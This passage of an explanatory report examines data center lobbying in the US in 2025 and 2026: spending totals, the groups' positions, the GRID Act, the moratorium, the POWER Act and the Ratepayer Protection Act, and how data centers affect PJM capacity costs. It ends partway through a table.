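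Double counting can inflate the total because a client and its outside lobbying firm both report the firm's fee. If a utility spends $500,000 in a quarter, including $60,000 for an outside firm, adding the two reports gives $560,000. This is probably a minor problem in the Techstrong figure. There were only 53 filings for the 50 organizations, so very few could overlap if Shimel added up only those filings. Money spent on lobbying about other issues distorts the figure much more.

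The totals that Larreal and colleagues gathered for October to December 2025 have the same weakness.

| Organization | All federal lobbying, October to December 2025 | Interest in data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | More than $4 million | Owns them |
| Google | $3.4 million | Owns them |
| Edison Electric Institute | $2.33 million | Represents investor-owned utilities |
| Oracle | More than $2 million | Owns and uses them |
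| OpenAI | More than $1 million | Uses them to train and run AI |
| Siemens | Almost $1 million | Sells automation and fire safety systems |
| Exelon | $460,000 | Supplies electricity |
| Ecolab | More than $400,000 | Sells cooling and water services |
| American Electric Power | $360,000 | Supplies electricity |
| Bloom Energy | $330,000 | Sells fuel cells for on-site power |

These sums come to about $15 million. Google accounts for more than a fifth of that, even though its report mentioned only foreign data centers. The smaller companies may well have devoted a larger share of their lobbying to data centers. Bloom Energy had reason to, since American Electric Power renewed an agreement to buy Bloom's fuel cells in January 2026, bringing the deal's value to $2.65 billion.

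Some lobbying reports cover only data center policy, so all of the money in them can be attributed to it. For example, a report in the U.S. Senate database that Stacey Scholl signed on January 7, 2026, has one entry under energy and another under science, and both describe the same work on "data center operations and development". Adding up all such reports would give a minimum for total spending on data center lobbying. Nobody appears to have done so, and the sum would leave out the biggest spenders, whose reports cover many subjects.

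### The Data Center Coalition, quarter by quarter

The Data Center Coalition comes closest to spending on a single issue, because its members build and operate data centers. Its reports cover permits, grid connections, taxes, supply chains, workforce and the Ratepayer Protection Act, most of which is data center policy in a broad sense.

No single source covers spending for the whole period. OpenSecrets gave totals for the first three quarters of 2025 in a newsletter now in the Archive of Political Emails, and Larreal and colleagues covered the fourth. *Data Center Lobbying Muscle Shifts To Statehouses As Local Battles Boil*, an article in the real estate news outlet Bisnow, covers early 2026 and also relies on OpenSecrets. Shimel gives only a growth rate for the second quarter of 2026, 284% over a year earlier.

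| Quarter | Federal lobbying by the Data Center Coalition |
|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $123,000 |
| April to June 2025 | $125,000 |
| July to September 2025 | $360,000 |
| October to December 2025 | More than $500,000 |
| January to March 2026 | $420,000 |
| April to June 2026 | About $480,000, calculated from the growth rate |
| July to September 2026 | No published figure |

The arithmetic supports the calculated figure of $480,000. It is exactly 284% more than $125,000, and no other multiple of $10,000, the unit in which lobbyists are supposed to report, gives that percentage. Shimel worked from the filings, so the match also supports OpenSecrets' figure of $125,000 for spring 2025.

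The figure for late 2025 is the least reliable. Larreal and colleagues wrote that the coalition's spending of more than $500,000 included "$50,000 specifically" on data center lobbying, but lobbying reports don't divide spending by issue. The $50,000 more likely came from a separate report by an outside firm, and the law firm Akin Gump had registered to lobby for the coalition in July 2025. Because the coalition also has its own lobbyists, the total it reports should already include the firm's fee. If Larreal and colleagues added the two amounts together, the correct total is $50,000 lower, perhaps as little as $450,000, and the apparent drop in early 2026 would be much smaller.

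Most of the increase in the coalition's spending came in the second half of 2025. Spending nearly tripled between the second and third quarters, and by the end of the year it was close to its level in spring 2026. The coalition had built up its lobbying before the Ratepayer Protection Act existed and before POLITICO counted more than 200 groups. Hiring Akin Gump explains only part of the $235,000 jump. Even if the firm charged $50,000 in its first quarter, that would be about a fifth of the increase.

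The coalition spent about $2 million over the six quarters. This is a poor measure of the industry's spending, because the coalition's largest members also lobby for themselves. Amazon alone spent more than $4 million in the last quarter of 2025, many times the coalition's budget for that quarter.

### Utilities and Food & Water Watch

Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, spent $3.5 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026, and Southern Company, which owns utilities in the Southeast, spent $3.2 million. According to Cama, these were the two highest totals in the energy sector. Food & Water Watch, which wants a national moratorium, reported less than $5,000.

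The ratio is a poor measure of the fight over data centers, though. The utilities' totals cover every federal issue they lobbied on. They could also include some state lobbying and appeals to the public, if the companies chose to report under the tax code's definitions. PG&E's filings in California are a separate record. Food & Water Watch's total leaves out most of what an advocacy group does, such as organizing residents, publishing research and campaigning for local bans. The group's report for the quarter mentions only a proposed grant program on "data center impact and local capacity".

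PG&E and Southern are not typical utilities. American Electric Power, a large Midwestern utility, spent about a tenth as much as PG&E in the last quarter of 2025. Food & Water Watch was one of several environmental groups that lobbied on the other side, and Cama gives no spending figure for another, the Sierra Club.

The comparison also treats utilities and environmentalists as opponents on every question. Utilities earn money by serving data centers, but they don't want their other customers to pay for a project that never opens. Some utilities would support rules that consumer advocates want.

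Shimel argues that households and small businesses have "the fewest lobbyists in the room" although they may end up paying. This is very likely true of paid federal lobbyists. Measuring the gap would require figures for data center lobbying alone, from groups on both sides.

### Technology and AI companies

The largest technology companies spend more on lobbying than almost anyone else with a stake in data centers, but their total spending has not risen with the number of organizations lobbying on them. Meta spent $5.9 million from July to September 2026, the most of any Big Tech company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). That was about the same as in the spring and less than the $7.1 million it spent in the first quarter (Munis, 2026, *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*). The first-quarter figure was itself about $900,000 below Meta's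 total a year earlier.

By contrast, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second and 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO. POGO's article doesn't break down the total by company. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Issue One.

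Those three amounts add up to about $4.4 million, but POGO's growth rate implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. Neither organization explains the difference. POGO may have added outside firms' reports to the companies' own, which would count some fees twice, or it may have included late or corrected filings. Combining the two sources would be misleading, because comparing POGO's $7.5 million with Issue One's $4.4 million would give a 70% increase in one quarter, about three times the increase that POGO found.

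Issue One counted $41.8 million in lobbying spending by a wider group of 11 technology companies and their trade associations between January and June 2026. The subtitle of its analysis gives the period as April to June, but the average of $230,000 a day is correct only for six months. The total was 10% higher than in the first half of 2025, a small rise compared with the doubling in the number of groups lobbying on data centers. The difference could mean that existing lobbyists took up a new subject, but the evidence is weak because the 11 companies include several social media firms with little interest in electricity rates.

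Bisnow's article reports that Big Tech spent more than $1.1 billion on federal lobbying over two years, but gives no source. That is much larger than the roughly $167 million that the companies and associations Issue One tracks would spend in two years at the rate it found. The $1.1 billion may include more companies or other kinds of political spending, but without an explanation it is not usable as a total for federal lobbying.

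POGO notes that the companies disagree about regulation and that some favor more oversight. Their lobbying also covers government contracts, export rules and AI safety. Even a precise spending total would therefore be a poor measure of lobbying on data centers.

### The "Connects" advertising groups

Federal lobbying reports also leave out advertising aimed at the public. Baumhardt (2026), in *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states*, traced nearly identical television and social media ads to seven groups that the Data Center Coalition had created: Indiana Connects, Connected Ohio, North Carolina Connects, Oregon Connects, Pennsylvania Connects, Texas Connects and Virginia Connects. The 30-second ads show families, a nurse and a business owner, and the Oregon version ends by describing data centers as "committed to paying their costs, so Oregon families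 don't."

The ads are closely tied to state politics. Oregon Connects registered as a nonprofit on March 4, 2026, the same day the Oregon House passed a one-year pause on one of the state's tax breaks for data centers. Groups in other states appeared while legislatures and local governments there were considering their own limits.

North Carolina Connects spent nearly $370,000 on more than 740 television ads in about a month, or roughly $500 per ad, according to Federal Communications Commission records. The coalition spent just over $250,000 on all advertising in 2024. If North Carolina Connects kept up its monthly pace for a full quarter, it would spend about $1.1 million in one state, more than twice what the coalition spent on federal lobbying in spring 2026.

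The groups in Virginia and Pennsylvania each spent heavily on television too, but there is no total for all seven states. As of late July, the commission's data included no television spending for Oregon, Ohio or Indiana, although ads were already running on social media, which the data does not cover. It is also unclear who paid for the ads. Spokespeople for Oregon Connects declined to name its funders, and tax law does not require such groups to disclose them. The coalition had about $4.6 million in revenue in 2024, so it could have paid for some of the ads. A long campaign in seven states would probably need extra money from its members.

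Josh Levi, the coalition's president, told Baumhardt that the purpose was to explain how data centers work, why they matter to daily life and the economy, and how the industry uses water and pays for energy. Some politicians who want more data centers have asked for such explanations. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told Cama that builders had not been good at "explaining the value to the communities".

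The industry also believes the public is wrong about electric bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026) summarizes its case. Levi told a House subcommittee in 2025 that the coalition's members were committed to paying the full cost of their service, and cited a Virginia audit that found data centers there already did. In May 2026 the coalition released a review of more than 10 studies by the consulting firm E3, which found no historical evidence that data centers raise household bills under existing rates.

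However, the same review linked data centers to about half of a recent rise in capacity prices at PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. Capacity prices are what power plants receive for being available when demand is high. Utilities generally pass these wholesale costs on to all customers, so the slogan in the ads is at best incomplete.

Juan Carlos Ordóñez of the Oregon Center for Public Policy objected that companies committed to paying their costs would not accept hundreds of millions of dollars in property tax breaks. Levi was talking about energy, so the two statements are compatible, but viewers of a 30-second ad could easily take "their costs" to include taxes.

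### Election spending

Far more money went into the 2026 midterm elections, mostly to influence AI policy in general. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reported on September 29 that AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, along with a few executives and investors, had given over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it stays independent of candidates. Dark money groups spend on elections without disclosing their donors.

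In April, Michael Beckel of Issue One had already given Munis a slightly higher figure, almost $200 million. The two organizations presumably counted different donors or groups, since total contributions do not fall over time. Both figures leave out at least the last five weeks of the campaign, and nobody appears to have published a final total since the election.

There is no estimate of how much of the $180 million concerned data centers. The total cannot be treated as spending on a single campaign, because the donors disagreed on AI policy. In Illinois, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI backed opposing bills on how to hold AI companies responsible for extreme disasters.

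The amount of election money that clearly came from the data center industry is much smaller. *Data Center Coalition*, a page by VPAP, a nonprofit that tracks money in Virginia politics, shows that the coalition's political committee raised $490,100 between June 2024 and March 2025. All but $100 came from six contributions. The committee spent $186,067 and had about $304,000 left, but these figures end well before the midterms.

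Bisnow reports that Forge the Future, a political action committee with backing from Meta, spent $1.3 million in the Texas primaries, and that Elon Musk put $500,000 into state Senate races there. This spending is harder to attribute to data centers because Meta and Musk's companies build them but also have plenty of other business with the state.

Tiffany Muller of End Citizens United, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Bisnow that companies see influencing state legislators and county commissioners as a bargain compared with influencing Washington. So far, local races have not attracted money on the scale of federal ones. Sam Bernhardt of Food & Water Watch thinks open corporate spending in a town already angry about a data center would help the companies' opponents, but that some companies might wait until late in the campaign to spend.

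*Anti-data center candidates claim victory across the US in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), from the trade publication DCD, reported wins for opponents of data centers around the country in November. Most of the AI industry's money had other aims, so those results are weak evidence about whether it was well spent.

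## What the groups asked for

Lobbying reports list subjects and bill numbers but rarely show which side the filer took. An entry that names the moratorium bill looks the same whether the client wants Congress to pass or reject it. The groups' positions have to come from letters, testimony and public statements.

### Why the filings don't show who wanted what

Larreal and colleagues found that OpenAI's report for late 2025 lists "data centers and small business competitiveness" and Bloom Energy's lists "energy delivery challenges associated with demand for data centers". Neither entry mentions a policy that the company supports or opposes. Most readers would guess that both companies want more data centers, but only because they know that OpenAI uses them and Bloom Energy sells fuel cells to power them.

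The Edison Electric Institute's aim in listing "data center issues generally" is harder to guess. The institute represents investor-owned utilities, which profit from what they build for data centers but must justify their rates to state regulators. The phrase could mean lobbying for faster grid connections, for stricter contracts, or against a federal role in either.

According to Cama, Food & Water Watch reported lobbying for a grant program on "data center impact and local capacity". That entry could be misleading on its own, since a reader would probably think the group wanted federal money to help towns cope with data centers and would not learn that it supports a national moratorium.

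Public statements have weaknesses too, because groups write them to persuade, and a company can endorse a principle in public while working against a bill in private. They are better evidence of what a group will defend openly than of what its lobbyists ask for in meetings.

### Companies that build, use and power data centers

Technology companies and developers want power quickly and on the same terms as other large customers. The Data Center Coalition turned against the Ratepayer Protection Act after House members narrowed it to cover only data centers. Equal treatment is reasonable on engineering grounds, because a 200-megawatt factory needs much the same substation as a 200-megawatt data center, and other customers face the same risk if either closes early. The industry also says its members already pay the full cost of their service.

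The usual reply is that data centers are causing most of the growth in electricity demand. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report from New Jersey's utility regulator, cites a forecast that PJM's summer peak will rise from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030, largely because of data centers. Rules for every large customer would burden many factories that have not added demand.

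Companies also want rules that last. Matthew Leggett, an energy lobbyist at the firm K&L Gates, told Cama that investors need conditions to stay favorable "over time in a durable way". By that logic, a developer might prefer a moderately strict rule to a lenient one that the next Congress could reverse.

Jeremy Ortiz of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, told Larreal and colleagues that the institute seeks policies that "support responsible data center development" and protect Americans from cost shifts. The utilities' best argument is that large customers can help pay for the shared grid.

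Utilities also have a financial interest in growth, because regulators let them earn a profit on what they build. American Electric Power plans to spend almost $80 billion on generation and transmission over five years, according to E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices*. Its chief executive has raised the possibility of leaving the PJM grid, and major AI companies have pressed the Trump administration for answers about connecting to it. Utilities and technology companies therefore share some frustrations, but they disagree about who should bear the risk of a canceled project.

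Electric cooperatives and city-owned utilities have more to lose from a cancellation. They have no shareholders, so their customers would bear any loss that a contract didn't cover. A single large campus can also use more power than all of a small rural cooperative's other customers combined. Elizabeth Whitney, who lobbies for utilities of both kinds, told Cama that they want "an orderly structure that protects their ratepayers" and lets them serve data centers in a way that benefits the grid.

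The American Public Power Association, the trade group for city-owned utilities, reported a finding that growing demand lowered average electricity prices. In another article, it described a proposal to make new data centers bring their own power plants, so that other customers would not pay for uncertain forecasts. Together, the articles fit Whitney's description of utilities that want both the business and protection from its risks, though neither is an endorsement.

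### Manufacturers, consumer advocates and unions

Manufacturers that use a lot of power pay more when data centers drive up wholesale prices, and a badly written rule for large loads could also hurt them by covering their factories.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) blames capacity costs on utilities' forecasts of demand from data centers that haven't been built. PJM buys power plant capacity based on expected demand, so customers pay for growth that may never come. Forecast data centers accounted for $21.3 billion of the cost of three PJM auctions, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. The $47 billion over three years in the *Watchdog* headline is the total cost of those auctions. Factories that compete with others outside PJM still have a serious grievance.

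Some consumer advocates also doubt the forecasts. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), a state agency that represents households, objected to utilities' requests that PJM raise its forecast for large new customers. The requests for 2028 totaled 32 gigawatts of new data centers, and the office argued that PJM was expecting about as much growth as other forecasters expected for the whole country. It put the cost of building a one-gigawatt data center at about $30 billion. At that price, the projects in PJM's territory alone would cost $960 billion (the office wrote "more than $1 trillion").

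The office compared this sum with national spending in 2024 and projections for 2025. That comparison is weaker now that the five largest cloud companies plan more than $750 billion in capital spending for 2026 alone. But they will not spend most of it in PJM, so the office's doubts still seem justified. PJM appears to have shared them. Its forecast for the auction covering mid-2028 to mid-2029 included about 16 gigawatts of data center growth, roughly half of what the utilities had requested if the two figures cover the same projects.

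Building-trades unions also reported lobbying, but Cama does not say what they asked for. Their obvious interest is construction work, and sponsors of two bills have tried to appeal to them. The GRID Act would require project labor agreements, which set pay and working conditions before hiring begins, for the power plants that serve data centers. The moratorium bill would require union jobs, prevailing wages and apprenticeships at any data center built after the moratorium ends. The bill would probably not win over a union whose members are already working on a site, because it would stop their project first.

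### Environmental groups

*‘A better way to be relevant’* (Colman, 2026) reported that the Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council, Earthjustice and Food & Water Watch have all expanded national campaigns on data centers. They don't all want the same thing from Congress.

The Sierra Club has not endorsed a national moratorium. Its main request is disclosure, and it has supported some Democratic proposals, including emissions standards for data centers. Patrick Drupp, its climate policy director, told Cama that the public knows little about the facilities' electricity and water use, backup power or noise. Regulators need such information to set sensible limits. For example, they need to know how often backup generators run before limiting their use. Disclosure also attracts Republicans who would never vote for a moratorium.

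Food & Water Watch wants a national moratorium on new data centers. Supporters argue that Congress should write the rules before more are built, because later rules cannot undo all the damage. Someone would still have to pay for a power plant built for a canceled project, and a town can't easily remove a finished data center. The main argument against a national moratorium is that it would also stop projects that communities want and that would cover their own costs.

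The groups also have institutional reasons to take up the issue. Colman reports that it could bring them money and volunteers after 18 months of defeats under the Trump administration. Jane Kleeb, who founded the rural organizing group BOLD Alliance, said it is easier to rally communities against a project than for one. Neither the groups' incentives nor the utilities' profits disprove their arguments.

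### The GRID Act, the moratorium and the POWER Act

Apart from the Ratepayer Protection Act, the bills that best show the divisions are the GRID Act, the moratorium and the POWER Act, which is Representative Chip Roy's disclosure bill.

| | GRID Act (S. 3852) | Moratorium (S. 4214, H.R. 9442) | POWER Act (H.R. 9019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Bernie Sanders (I), Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Chip Roy (R) |
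| Which data centers | Private ones of 20 megawatts or more | Those that run AI at scale, and some others over 20 megawatts | Projects that qualify for faster federal permits |
| Main requirement | All power must come from outside the grid | No construction or upgrades until Congress passes certain laws | The Energy Department must report to Congress each year |
| Last recorded stage | Senate committee | Senate and House committees | House committee |

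The U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026), or GRID Act, would bar private data centers of 20 megawatts or more from drawing any power from the grid, even as backup, starting 180 days after enactment. The minimum penalty would be $1 million a day. News reports usually describe the bill as making new data centers build their own power plants, which is a much weaker requirement.

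Data centers already operating could stay connected to the grid for up to 10 years after enactment, but they would need a new certificate from the Energy Secretary every year. To get one, a company would have to either show that its data center doesn't raise other customers' rates or pay credits to offset the increase. A half-built data center that hadn't opened by the deadline would get no grace period, even if it had a signed utility contract.

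The Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs* (2026) supports the bill on the grounds that separate power sources would keep data centers' costs off other people's bills. A data center with no grid connection needs no utility substation and adds no demand for utilities to meet, but it would still compete with them for gas and turbines, and it would pay nothing toward the shared grid. It would also need spare generators that would sit idle except during outages.

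Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026) reported that the proposal split AI and energy interests. Some critics of the industry would still keep data centers on the grid. Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, wants data centers to bring new power plants with them, but it argues in its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) that all customers and generators should remain connected. PolicySoup's bill-tracking entry *GRID Act* (2026) shows that the bill has been in the Senate energy committee since February.

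The moratorium bill is mostly about AI. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would immediately stop construction and upgrades, including at sites already under way. It covers any data center that develops or runs AI models "at scale", whatever its size, and any data center over 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or very power-dense server racks.

Work could resume only after Congress passed laws to ensure all of the following and expressly ended the moratorium:

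- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release.
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centers don't raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies.
- Affected communities can approve or reject each project.
- The projects create union jobs.

The moratorium would continue even if Congress completely solved the problem of electric bills. The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. The United States does not have such laws itself, and few other countries are likely to have them. Even chip makers with little interest in American electricity prices would have good reason to lobby against the bill.

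Ocasio-Cortez made the broader purpose clear in her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), where her statement mentions surveillance and deepfakes before electric bills. When Sanders introduced the Senate bill in March, the Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists 15 sponsors for the House version, up from 10 when it was introduced in June. All are Democrats, and neither version has moved beyond its first committees.

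Roy's bill has the most modest terms. In the Office of Rep. Chip Roy's *Rep. Roy Introduces POWER Act to Increase Transparency* (2026), Roy promises an accounting of "exactly how much water and energy these projects will use". The bill itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Public Oversight of Water and Energy Reporting Act* (2026), would require less. It covers only projects that qualify under a 2025 executive order on faster federal permits. The Energy Department would have to report how much water each project takes from public systems, what it cost to connect projects to the grid, and who paid.

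The bill calls for a report on energy use, which must include how many data centers generate all their own power and how many buy it, but it does not specifically require the kilowatt-hours used. It also does not require the companies to report anything, and the first report would not be due for two years. The report would supply little of what Drupp wants to know, although the information on who paid for grid connections would be valuable in disputes over cost shifts.

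An amendment from the Office of Sen. Dick Durbin would require operators to report energy and water use to the state every year for each data center with a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts. BillTrack50's *POWER Act Public Oversight of Water and Energy Reporting Act* (2026) shows that Roy's bill has been in committee since its introduction in May. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

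### How data centers affect costs in PJM

Most of the camps rely on a claim about whether data centers raise other people's electricity bills. The strongest evidence that they do comes from PJM's capacity market, which pays power plants to be available.

PJM forecasts the highest demand for a future year, adds a safety margin and holds an auction to buy enough capacity. A small increase in demand can be very expensive, because the higher price applies to all the capacity PJM buys. Suppose a region buys 100,000 megawatts at $100 per megawatt per day, which costs $3.65 billion a year. Data centers then add 5,000 megawatts, and the price rises to $150. Demand rises by 5%, but the total cost rises by 57%, to about $5.75 billion. The data centers pay about $270 million of this, and everyone else pays $1.8 billion more than before.

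Monitoring Analytics estimated the effect of existing and forecast data centers by comparing each auction's actual cost with what it would have cost without them. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) gives the latest results. The table's dollar figures for 2025/26 are calculated from totals for several auctions.

| Year, starting June 1 | Total capacity cost | Due to data centers | Share | Data center demand in the forecast |
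|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 64% | 7,927 megawatts |
| 2026/27 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% | 11,993 megawatts |
| 2027/28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% | 17,071 megawatts |
| 2028/29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% | 21,470 megawatts |

Over the four auctions, data centers account for $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total. Customers have not yet paid most of it. Nearly $13 billion is for years that begin in June 2027 or later.

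The data centers' share fell while their demand almost tripled, partly because prices were capped. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint about capacity costs, and the resulting agreement capped the price from the second auction on. Without the cap, the 2027/28 auction would have cost $26.3 billion, 60% more than it did. The cap held down bills but did not add power plants, and PJM bought 6,517 megawatts less than it needed to meet its reliability standard for that year.

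The other reason is that capacity would have become more expensive anyway. The cost not attributed to data centers was a little over $5 billion in the first auction and about $10 billion in the fourth. Monitoring Analytics considers data centers the primary reason for the tight market and high prices but acknowledges that they did not cause the whole increase. PJM blames the 2027/28 shortfall on both data centers and "global supply chain friction", and Lahvis and colleagues point to obstacles outside the market that slow power plant construction.

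These accounts are compatible because a shortage requires both high demand and limited supply. If developers could build plants quickly, the same data centers would raise prices much less. Monitoring Analytics removed the data centers from its calculation and held supply fixed, so its method attributes the full effect of their demand to them. A study that kept the data centers and added the delayed plants could attribute much of the same $29.4 billion to slow construction. The choice of method doesn't change what households pay, but lobbyists can use the first result to argue for charging data centers and the second to argue for easier permits.

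Data centers added $6.5 billion to PJM customers' costs in the auction for 2027/28, and $6.2 billion of that was for data centers not yet built, according to Utility Dive. This supports the manufacturers' complaint about forecasts. It also means data centers cannot be paying their share of the whole increase, because those that never open pay nothing.

In the first half of 2026, PJM's wholesale power cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour. Monitoring Analytics calculated that it would have cost $11.11 less, or about $103.40, without the data centers' effect on capacity. By that estimate, data centers raised the cost by 10.7%. The firm gives the increase as 9.7%, which is actually the data centers' share of the total cost. If a utility passed on the average amount in full, a home that used 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more each month.

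That figure does not include data centers' effect on the price of electricity itself or on transmission costs (Utility Dive, 2026). Wholesale power cost 50% more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and the price of energy accounted for about three fifths of the rise. Monitoring Analytics has not estimated how much of that share data centers caused. Fuel was the main cause of higher energy prices in 2025, so it would be wrong to assume that data centers explain the rest of the increase.

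### Average prices across the country

The best evidence for the industry's side comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center whose researchers have also worked with the consulting firm Brattle. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) covers the 48 contiguous states from 2019 to 2024. Average prices rose 23%, about the same as inflation. Adjusted for inflation, prices fell in 31 states and rose in 17.

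Wiser and colleagues then used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They compared each state's change in electricity price with its growth in electricity sales and seven other factors, including rooftop solar, renewable energy requirements and natural gas. A 10% increase in a state's electricity use went along with a price decrease of 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, give or take 0.1 cents.

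The likely explanation is the same as for the data center that pays more than it costs to serve. Much of utilities' recent spending went to repair or replace old wires, and when sales grow, each kilowatt-hour has to cover less of that cost. A presentation by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group listed several reasons for price increases above inflation, "none of which are load growth". Brattle's *Electricity Price Trends* (2026) reports that an update this year reached largely the same conclusions.

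The result is weaker evidence in favor of data centers than it first appears. Wiser and colleagues measured growth in all electricity use, not just use by data centers, and 48 states are a small sample. More importantly, when they looked only at residential prices, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Businesses led the growth in demand, and utilities have tended to divide costs in ways that favor large customers. Average prices can therefore fall while households benefit little or not at all.

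Low prices may also attract large customers, which would make growth look more helpful than it is. Wiser and colleagues think this problem is small over five years because customers don't change their use much in response to price. This reasoning is convincing for a state's existing residents, but less so for data center developers, who can choose among states before they build.

### Why both findings can be right

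The two sets of results hardly overlap in time. Wiser and colleagues' data end in 2024, and the first of the expensive PJM auctions did not affect bills until June 2025, so the data include none of the $29.4 billion. Wiser and colleagues also warn that the pattern may not hold if demand surges nationwide, or where new supply becomes much more expensive.

Spare capacity probably matters most. A utility with enough power plants and wires can add a data center cheaply and spread its fixed costs over more sales. In a region that is short of power plants, the same data center raises the price of capacity for everyone. Many states outside PJM have no comparable capacity auction, so a shortage there would raise customers' bills more slowly, as utilities built new plants and asked regulators to let them recover the cost.

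Comparing states would also be a poor way to detect PJM's problem, even with newer data. If data centers in Virginia raise capacity prices throughout the region, customers in New Jersey pay more even though demand in their own state has barely grown. A regression like the Berkeley one would count New Jersey as a state with little growth and rising prices, which would make growth look beneficial. A better test would compare household bills inside and outside PJM before and after June 2025, and measure demand growth across the whole region.

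On current evidence, data centers have raised other customers' costs in PJM since mid-2025. There is no good evidence that they did so nationwide before then. The industry's claim that it covers its own costs may be accurate for the substations and wires that serve its buildings, but not for PJM's capacity costs. Opponents overstate the effect when they apply PJM's numbers to the whole country.

Monitoring Analytics proposes to hold a separate auction for data centers to keep capacity costs off other customers' bills. Data centers would sign 15-year contracts directly with new power plants, and the two parties would bear the loss if either failed. Other customers would no longer pay for forecasts that turned out to be wrong. The firm would prefer to make large new data centers wait for a connection until there is enough capacity to serve them, which conflicts with the developers' demand for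 power as soon as possible.

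## How one bill changed: the Ratepayer Protection Act

The Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340 in the House, S. 5028 in the Senate) came closer to passing Congress than any other bill written mainly to protect customers from data center costs. House members first wrote it to cover all very large electricity customers, then narrowed it to data centers. The change led steelmakers to support the bill and the Data Center Coalition to withdraw its support. The House passed the narrower bill with only three votes against, and two weeks later the Senate blocked it.

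### The proposed standard

Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced the bill on June 18, 2026. Under a standard in the bill as introduced, any utility that serves a "large-load customer" should set rates that recover from that customer "the full, incremental cost of any generation, transmission, or distribution upgrade" needed to serve it, even if the customer cancels its contract or stops buying power. Before making an upgrade, the utility must also get financial assurances or contributions from the customer to cover the cost.

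Incremental cost is the extra cost of serving one customer. Suppose a utility already plans to replace an old substation for $40 million, then builds a $60 million one because a data center is moving in. The incremental cost is $20 million, and the other $40 million stays in general rates. The data center's owner would want to show that the utility had planned most of the work anyway, and consumer advocates would want to show that it hadn't. Shimel notes that the bill has no uniform method for calculating incremental cost, so each state would have to settle these disputes itself.

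Cancellations would be simpler. In the earlier example of a $60 million substation, a developer that canceled would owe the full cost instead of $45 million, and the utility would have a guarantee before it started building.

The standard would do much less about wholesale prices, because it covers only upgrades and not the capacity costs that data centers have added in PJM.

### States could reject it

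The bill would add the standard to a list in the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA). According to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026), Congress wrote PURPA in response to the energy crises of the 1970s, to push states to consider ways of reducing costs. A state commission must hold a hearing on each standard Congress adds and decide whether to adopt it. If the commission declines, it must publish its reasons, but no federal agency can overrule it.

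Commissions would have to begin within one year of the bill's enactment and decide within two. If the president had signed the bill in October 2026, some states might not have decided until October 2028, and developers could have signed contracts under the old rules in the meantime. City-owned utilities and cooperatives that set their own rates would hold their own proceedings.

Many states would not have to do even that. The bill exempts a state from the new deadlines for any utility if, before enactment, the state had adopted a comparable standard, its commission had held a proceeding on one, or its legislature had voted on one. The exemption applies whatever the outcome of the proceeding or vote, so a state whose legislature had rejected such a standard would still qualify.

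Supporters often described the bill as if it were binding. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's press release *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* includes a promise that the bill "will ensure that data centers pay their own way". Shimel points out that the summary in the same release has state commissions only "consider a strategy". The sponsors were sometimes more careful. Evans acknowledged during the committee process that the bill imposed no federal mandate, and Castor called it "an important first step".

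### Who counted as a large-load customer

None of the public House texts uses the words "data center". The fight was over the definition of a large-load customer, which changed twice.

A discussion draft from April 22, 2026, covered nonresidential customers with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts at one site if the facilities shared a single connection to the grid. The bill introduced in June dropped the single-connection condition, which a developer might have used to avoid the rule by dividing a campus between two connections. A later amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), would replace the bill's entire text. It kept the 100-megawatt cutoff but added a test of what the electricity is for.

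The effect is easiest to see with invented customers, each asking for new service after the bill becomes law.

| New customer | April draft | Bill introduced in June | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150-megawatt data center with one grid connection | Covered | Covered | Covered |
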